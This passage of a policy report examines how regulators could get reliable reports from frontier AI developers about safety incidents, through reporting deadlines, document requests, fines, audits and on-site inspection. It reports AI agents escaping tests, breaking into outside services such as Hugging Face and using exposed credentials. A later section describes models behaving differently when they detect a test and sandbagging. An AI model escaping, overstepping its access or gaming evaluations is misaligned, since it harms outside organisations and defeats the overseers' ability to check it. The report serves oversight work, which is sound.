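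An official who waited for the August version would have had a better explanation but no chance to help during the incident. It is sensible to require both an early report and later updates, as the Code does. If OpenAI had filed on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August. This will work only if officials don't punish honest mistakes in a first report. Otherwise, lawyers will hold the report back until they have checked every sentence.

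### Narrow or wide

The state definitions are narrow because legislators wanted reports about catastrophes, but a near miss often provides the same warning without the deaths. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, has a similar weakness. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only when they happen outside structured testing. The bill names the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, yet it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, which happened during a structured test.

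A very wide definition could instead bury the serious cases, because agents often break small rules and companies would have to report every unexpected action. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 38 people in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team this summer. A company could also hide a bad incident by filing it among hundreds of trivial ones.

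A rule based on boundaries might avoid both problems. It could require a developer to report whenever its model used an outside organisation's computers in a way that neither the developer nor the organisation had authorised. This would cover the Hugging Face, wiki and Anthropic cases without requiring proof of injury or deception. Whether it covered the RubyGems case would depend on what the agents did there. The number of reports should be manageable, since OpenAI's July review found only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services.

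### Near misses in aviation

Aviation collects reports of near misses through a voluntary system that protects the people who file them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

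In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

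The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Airlines must separately and immediately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents. This mandatory list can stay short because the system collects reports of near misses. Küsters points out that independent accident investigation in aviation also covers test flights, the nearest equivalent to the tests in which the 2026 AI incidents happened.

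Anonymity would be harder to protect in frontier AI than in aviation. With only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, an official could easily guess which company had sent an anonymous report about a swarm of agents. The waiver would transfer better. A developer that promptly reported an unintended escape could avoid a fine for the escape itself, provided it had not had a similar one recently. Without that condition, a company could keep having the same accident and stay protected. The system could also accept reports from individual employees, such as the OpenAI staff who saw the first signs in May.

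Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it. They would therefore have to supplement mandatory reports, as they do in aviation.

### New York's rule for financial firms

Since 2017, New York has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Department of Financial Services, which now also houses DIGIT, enforces the rule. A firm must report an incident if it has to notify another authority about it, if the incident is reasonably likely to cause material harm to an important part of its operations, or if the incident puts ransomware into an important part of its systems. It must also keep the department informed of significant new facts.

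The RAISE Act sets the same 72-hour deadline but defines a reportable incident much more narrowly. A bank that lost control of its servers as Hugging Face did would probably have to report likely harm to its operations, whether or not anyone was injured. A frontier developer that lost control of a model would have no such duty unless someone was hurt or the model had used deception. The RAISE Act is stricter about when the 72 hours begin. Under the financial rule, they begin when the firm "determines" that an incident has occurred, which gives the firm some reason to put off deciding. Under the RAISE Act, a developer cannot gain time by putting off that decision once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

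The financial rule also shows that enforcing a deadline can depend on inspections. In 2021 the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million in a settlement with the department, partly because it had not reported a 2019 breach of an employee's email account. The department learned of the breach when it inspected the firm in 2020. It is unclear whether DIGIT will be able to inspect a developer's records in the same way. If it cannot, it may have to rely on outside researchers to find unreported incidents, as the EU did with the wiki and RubyGems.

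## Requesting documents, answering, and penalties

An incident report contains what the developer chose to include. In the EU, the AI Office can request more information and fine the developer if its answer is false or incomplete. California and New York clearly specify what developers must file, but their officials have much less explicit power to demand more.

### From conversation to fine

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. In these dialogues, engineers on both sides can clear up a misunderstanding in an hour. But the Act's fine for misleading information seems to cover only answers to formal requests, so an official who hears something important in a dialogue should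 ask for it again in a formal written request.

The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but under the European Commission's text of the article, the company remains fully responsible for what they write. The Act sets no standard deadline. A company that needs more time must ask before its deadline passes and give reasons.

EU competition law has two kinds of request for information. A company may ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision, may face daily penalties until it does, and can challenge the decision in court. Article 91 of the AI Act does not draw this distinction, but the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information".

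It is therefore unclear whether a developer can safely ignore a simple request, and a developer has little to gain from testing this. *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and makes no exception for simple ones. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said before August that requests would become "mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would send a second request if a company did not answer the first, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored both.

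In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held since 1989 that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even damaging ones, but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies here. An official can ask for a test log but should not ask, "Why did you fail to assess this risk?"

If the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* in the same edition, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel, without first showing that a document request failed. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that host the model.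 It can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would keep the developer from learning the test questions. The developer may object to an outside expert whose independence it doubts.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can then request corrections, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. A company can avoid this by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission finds the commitments satisfactory, it can make them legally binding and take no further action. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

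In an emergency, the Commission can skip most of this sequence. The procedural rules let it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests an infringement. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected to the draft rule in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that EU law grants such a power only over AI systems, that an order could affect many products built on the model, and that the company would have no right to be heard. The final rules kept the power. The first objection is the most serious because an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the Act, and a company that received such an order would probably make that argument in court. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an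 interim order as a ground for a fine.

Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions but may not show them to the company, so the engineers best able to rebut a technical finding may see only part of the evidence. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

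The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have worked out whether they are covered, written their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then.

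Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. In October she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

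Questions about copyright went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. (An agency report carried by Inside IT gives the same number for all the requests, including those on safety.) Some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers therefore have a good reason to answer informal questions, and a formal request does not necessarily mean that a company is doing worse than one that did not receive one.

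### OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Both American companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. Constantin reports that the office judged these documents insufficient before sending its requests.

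A Commission spokesperson later described the questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a further round.

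The companies could dispute whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which explains why officials should care about the escape but does not show that legislators gave them power over it.

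A company might refuse to answer by arguing that information about an exempt test cannot be "necessary" to assess its compliance. This would be risky for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both sell models that the Act clearly covers, and the same security team may protect those models and the unreleased ones.

Both companies replied. In early December the Commission was still assessing their answers, and Stanciuc reports that it could open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has not found an infringement or fined either company. Uuk reports that an open letter from CeSIA, two other organisations and several researchers urges the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

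### A request that officials can check

Questions like the ones the spokesperson described are easy to answer badly. The number of incidents a company reports depends on what it calls an incident, and it can answer a question about improved security with a long, open-ended essay.

Take the invented developer Larkfield again. Suppose that during a test on 14 September 2027, its model Heron uses another company's servers without permission. The AI Office could ask Larkfield to "describe how it monitors Heron and responds to unusual behaviour". Larkfield could truthfully send its policy, which would not show what anyone did that night. The following request is harder to evade:

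> 1. The network monitor's alert log for all Heron test runs from 1 to 30 September 2027, including alerts that staff dismissed, as a CSV file with every original field.
> 2. The on-call engineer's ticket for each alert marked "high", with its edit history.
> 3. The record, made at the time, of the decision to continue or stop testing after 14 September, with the name and post of the person who decided.
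> 4. For any item that does not exist, the name of the person who looked for it, and where and when they looked.
> 5. For anything withheld or redacted, its date, its author and the reason.

Each of the first three items identifies a document, a period, an author or a form, so both sides can tell whether Larkfield has supplied it. The official can also check the items against one another. If the log shows 40 high alerts and Larkfield sends 38 tickets, the official can ask for the other two.

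The request is for records from September because anyone who writes an account in November knows the outcome, and a lawyer will probably have edited the account. The engineer's ticket may be poorly written and wrong about the cause, but it shows what the engineer believed when there was still time to act. A new explanation can help officials understand a log, as long as Larkfield labels the explanation as new and attaches the log.

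Under the fourth item, Larkfield has to state that a missing record does not exist. If the record turns up later, the Commission can pursue Larkfield for a specific false or incomplete answer.

A precise request can name only documents that officials know about. They could first ask for a list of every tool that monitored the test, what each one recorded and how long Larkfield keeps the records. But waiting for the list takes time, and a company might routinely delete its logs after 30 days. Article 91 does not expressly allow officials to order a company to preserve records, so they should request short-lived logs immediately and leave policies and minutes for later.

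They should also avoid asking for "all documents relating to Heron". Larkfield could object that most of them are unnecessary, or comply by sending half a million files.

### Answering well

The law firm WSGR advises developers to decide before a request arrives who will be responsible for the answer, who will review it for legal issues and who will check its accuracy. Developers should also confirm which models the rules already cover, since they generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

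For the Heron request, Larkfield should give each item to someone who works with the records, because a lawyer might not know that the monitor keeps dismissed alerts in a separate file. It should then record which file answers which item and who checked it. If it has not yet found two of the tickets, it should say so and give a date for its next update. The answer would still be incomplete, but it would be much harder to call misleading.

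Larkfield must also send its answer digitally with a qualified electronic signature, and the answer counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. A file that officials cannot open does not count as received, though Larkfield would get a chance to fix it. The Commission can also require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, so marking every page "business secret" is not enough to protect it.

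### Spotting a weak answer

Officials can often recognise an evasive answer before they check any of its facts.

| Answer | Warning sign | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor all test runs around the clock." | Present tense, with no date or number | The log for 14 September |
| A polished memo on the incident | Its creation date is after the request | The records its author used |
| "No released model was involved." | The request was about all models | The same question for unreleased ones |
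| "Staff reviewed 99% of alerts within an hour." | An average can hide the one alert that matters | A list of the other 1% |
| "We found no evidence of further access." | Perhaps nobody looked, or the logs had gone | What staff searched, and for which dates |
| 40 tickets in nearly identical wording | The edit history shows changes on one day | The earlier versions |

None of these signs proves that a company is hiding something. For example, an engineer may have tidied the tickets to make them readable. An honest company can easily show this by answering the follow-up question.

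Regulators sometimes discover only years later that an answer was misleading. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would link them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017, after finding that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. If the Commission had requested the engineers' notes on account matching, it might have found the problem before approving the purchase.

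### Demanding more in California and New York

Suppose Larkfield's internal-use summary to California mentions a worrying test in one sentence. The Office of Emergency Services can ask for the test report, but SB 53 does not require Larkfield to provide it. The office could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who has a general power to subpoena documents in an investigation and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. New York's Attorney General has a similar power. But opening an investigation is a big step over one unclear sentence, whereas the AI Office can simply send another request.

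New York may narrow this difference. Its act makes large developers name a person to receive officials' inquiries, so legislators evidently expected DIGIT to ask questions. But naming a contact does not oblige a developer to produce the documents DIGIT requests. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require, for instance, that every internal-use summary list the tests behind it and attach the report on any test that reached a threshold. Developers would then have to submit these documents with their filings, and DIGIT would not need to request them one at a time.

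US federal officials can also demand documents under older laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas. They are far more useful for investigating a company suspected of misleading or harming consumers than for understanding an unreleased model.

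### The penalties for a large company

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The states use fixed amounts. The table applies each maximum to a company with turnover of $50 billion.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
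|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, no disclosure statement for a year, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.0007% | 4 minutes |

South Korea's maximum is lower still, at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

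The state totals could grow if a court counted each misleading sentence or each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, but California would need 1,500 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the EU's limit. The EU's limit is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. If the company's turnover had been $17 billion the year before, the Commission could fine it at most $510 million.

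The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for breaking the safety rules. In EU competition law, the maximum for a misleading answer is a tenth of the maximum for the infringement itself, so a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to lie. It has less reason to lie under the AI Act. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, and it also takes account of commitments made under a code of practice, so most fines will probably be far below the maximum. Facebook's fine under EU competition law was about 0.4% of its annual revenue.

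### Do small fines deter?

A fine deters best when the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose the $50 billion company would lose $400 million by delaying a release for a month to finish its safety tests. A New York fine of $3 million would not change that decision even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU's maximum fine would change it if the company thought its chance of paying in full was more than 27%. A fine of 0.4% of turnover, like Facebook's, would be $200 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

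The same small fine may work well for a duty that takes little work. A company can write New York's disclosure statement in a few days, so $1,000 a day should be enough to make it file, unless it badly wants to hide one of its owners. The state fines are least convincing for the duty to follow a safety framework, because that duty can require a company to delay a valuable product.

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it penalises. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. A frontier developer might treat a $1 million penalty the same way, although it would also face a public lawsuit from an Attorney General.

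That lawsuit may matter more to the company than the money. A judgment that it lied about catastrophic risk could drive away customers, especially governments and banks, and help other people sue. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Companies that sell themselves as careful have more to lose from such a judgment than others, so the threat to reputation is likely to have the least effect on the developers that most need deterring.

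The EU's power to take a model off the market is a greater threat than its fines. If a quarter of the company's $50 billion in annual revenue came from Europe and depended on one model, a three-month suspension would cost it about $3.1 billion, roughly twice the maximum fine. But a suspension would also deprive many European businesses of a tool they rely on, so the company may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

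## Checking that the documents are true

A developer can answer every request in full and still give officials a false picture. Suppose Larkfield's framework leaves the decision on Heron's dangerous capabilities to the chief risk officer, and the file contains a decision the officer signed on time. In fact, the head of research made the decision at a meeting, and the risk officer signed the form that evening without opening the test results. Every document is genuine and none is missing, but the independent check the framework promises never happened.

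Officials can discover this only by comparing the file with something outside it. The table lists ways to do so, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between companies | A missing test or an implausible figure | A bad practice that every company shares |
| Whistleblowers | A false record that insiders know about | A problem nobody has noticed or dares to report |
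| Compliance review | A broken promise in the framework | A framework that promises too little |
| Audit | Careless testing, selective results, weak controls | Careful deception, unless the auditor has very deep access |
| The authority's own model tests | Abilities that the developer missed or understated | Poor decisions by people, and models that behave differently under test |
| Inspectors who stay on site | Shortcuts and changes between reports | Whatever staff hide or inspectors have grown used to |

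### Comparison and whistleblowers

Officials can compare companies using the documents they already hold. If four developers report that 1% to 5% of their monitoring alerts were serious and a fifth reports none all year, officials should ask the fifth how its staff classify alerts. That company may have safer models, or a monitor that detects very little. Comparison works badly when companies all share a weakness, which is quite likely because staff move between a few firms that use similar tests.

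An employee could tell officials that the risk officer's signature was a formality. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among that state's additions to the Californian model. In the EU, the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

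Silence from employees is weak evidence that a developer's documents are true. Staff may fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or doubt that a report would change anything, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Staff may also have a financial reason to stay silent, because a delayed release can reduce the value of everyone's shares. The paper cites research in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward.

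A report can also be mistaken or malicious. It is most useful for telling an official which record to request.

### Reviewing compliance with the framework

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires a separate adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. In a voluntary review, the company chooses and pays the reviewer and decides what to publish.

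Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could do the work and found none strong in every respect. The Big Four accounting firms know how to test compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review. A sensible compromise is for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire a specialist as a subcontractor.

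The result depends heavily on what evidence the reviewer sees. In Larkfield's case, the four kinds of evidence would answer different questions:

| Evidence | Example | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, board minutes | The risk officer has formal authority to decide |
| Procedural | The signed form, the release checklist | Someone completed the form on time |
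| Operational | Staff interviews, messages, watching people work | Whether the officer read the results and could have refused |
| Technical | Test logs, access to the model | Whether the results were correct |

Larkfield would pass a review that used only the first two kinds. The cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues suggest uses only the first kind. They consider it feasible for a company's first review, but it would give the public very little reason for confidence.

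Deeper access increases the risk that a reviewer will leak secrets or become a target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers work in a secure room on its premises and logging every file they open.

The reviewer also needs a standard. One option is to grade each promise as the framework words it, which takes little work but leaves a vague promise open to almost any reading. Another is to turn each promise into controls, which are specific steps that are either in place or not. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Controls are easier to test, but a company that writes its own could choose ones that are easy to meet. When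 a promise is too vague to test, the reviewer should report that instead of giving a pass.

Annual reviews are common in other industries. Staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know a reviewer is coming, so a review before each major release would at least encourage compliance when it matters most. A company can also commit in advance to delay releases until it has fixed failures in key areas. Without such a commitment, it can release a model immediately after a review that found serious failures.

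### What an audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company's claims and also judge its practices against the law and industry best practice. It defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
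|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through its normal interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, part of the model's inner workings | Negligence and selective reporting of tests | Hidden models, long-running concealment |
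| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

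Even an honest and competent level 1 audit would probably miss Larkfield's empty signature. At that level the auditor accepts much of what the company says and typically concludes that they "found no evidence" of a particular danger. A level 2 auditor might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. A customer who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell which level of audit was done, so every published audit should state its level.

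Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at level 1.

An auditor can also assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An audit of OpenAI's best-known product in June 2026 could have been entirely favourable without covering the research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computers. If Larkfield's records account for only half of what its chips did last quarter,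 the other half could include an undisclosed training run.

Audit findings can go out of date within weeks, because a developer may change a filter or give a model new tools. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. These conditions would resemble those in an EU model report, except that someone outside the company would monitor them.

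### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can replace a strict one. In two well-known warnings from financial auditing, the auditors of Enron and Wirecard approved accounts that proved to be false. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit payment that depends on the audit's result and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. They would also limit how much an audit firm earns from one client. In other fields the benchmark is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet with only a handful of frontier developers.

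The alternatives include payment by insurers, a regulator-managed fund, or an industry levy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance, which would put an insurer's capital at risk if it judged a developer too leniently. This gives the insurer a reason to be strict, but only up to the policy limit, since an insurer with $1 billion at stake would lose the same amount in a $100 billion catastrophe as in a $1 billion one.

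The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the change in payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

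Some supporters of AI audits have an interest in the outcome. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out audits or insure audited companies. Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Someone without such an interest should check the cost estimates, though these interests do not refute the supporters' arguments.

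Under the White House accord, six companies promised to hire auditors. Each company will hire its own, so the auditors will face the same conflict of interest.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, will make audits compulsory, though not immediately. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois was the third state to enact an AI safety law for large developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

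The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). During 2027 large developers must publish a safety framework, much as in California and New York. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents match New York's, but the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The act also creates confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

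From 2028, each large developer must retain a qualified auditor with no financial interest in it. According to a fact sheet by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to both state authorities. If officials receive only the redacted report, they may not be able to check how the auditor reached its conclusions. The auditor can examine unreleased models without complications, because the text published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same exception for outside evaluation as the laws of California and New York.

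Cooley (2026) sees the act as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, and compares it with the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The audits can demonstrate this only for what a company's framework covers, because, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, auditors test each company against its own framework. A company whose framework promises little could pass easily, so the audit may give lawyers another reason to advise against precise promises. The developer also still hires the auditor. The ban on a financial interest presumably prevents the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

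New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it. The NYU centre attributes the removal partly to industry influence. Technology companies also lobbied hard in Illinois, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on people inside the company to do its checking. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has too few staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify parts of the design on its behalf. They remain on the manufacturer's payroll. By the later stages of the 737 MAX programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing.

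The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn still thought it operated only in rare, high-speed conditions, and agreed to leave it out of the training requirements. Faulty sensor readings then set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

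In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. A congressional investigation had also uncovered a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported "undue pressure". In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it illegal to interfere with it.

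The case supports a narrower conclusion more firmly than it supports the general warning about self-certification that Brundage and colleagues draw from it. Delegation was an old practice, and most delegated work caused no disaster. In this case the design changed after the regulator had formed its view, and the people who knew about the change had reasons not to report it. An AI official who relies on a developer's safety team should therefore speak to its members without their managers present, require notice of any change that makes an earlier assessment too optimistic, and personally check the few items on which the whole argument depends.

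### When a model behaves differently under test

An authority can avoid relying on the company's staff by testing the model itself, as the AI Office may do under Article 92, but the people who can do this are scarce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's hiring problems to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to represent every member state. Commissioner Virkkunen said in October 2026 that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

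Checking is difficult partly because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers in West Virginia uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

An AI model can start to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Developers train models on many test-like tasks and reward good behaviour in them, so a model can learn to respond to signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy set of files or an invented company name. It may then follow rules that it would break in real use. It may also do worse on a dangerous task than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

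More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because they only measure more precisely how often Heron breaks rules in tests, which can be far less often than in real use. Suppose Heron breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and never breaks a rule in those. Its rate in tests is then only 1 in 1,000. If Larkfield runs 1,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that it sees no violations. If Heron behaved the same way in tests as in real use, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

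Test results are therefore better at proving danger than safety. If Heron breaks into a well-defended system, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. Before accepting a reassuring result, an official should ask to see:

- logs of real use, chosen by the official, beside logs of tests on similar tasks;
- how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and whether it behaved better in those runs;
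- results after the testers removed obvious signs of a test, for example by replaying real tasks;
- results with the safeguards off and after some extra training on the dangerous task, since a sudden jump in the score suggests that the first result was too low;
- evidence that the model in the test is the one in use, and that the developer did not train it on the test questions.

None of this evidence is conclusive. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its behaviour, so if it doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the test had no influence. The logs of real use are probably the most valuable evidence, for the same reason that the measurements on the road were.

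### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. A plant normally has at least two inspectors. They walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, attend meetings and read the operators' logs. The plant must give them an office and the same access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

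A resident inspector can compare a maintenance record with the pump it describes. An inspector at an AI company could similarly watch what the on-call engineer does when an alert arrives. This might have drawn attention to the warnings at OpenAI in June 2026 while the test was still running.

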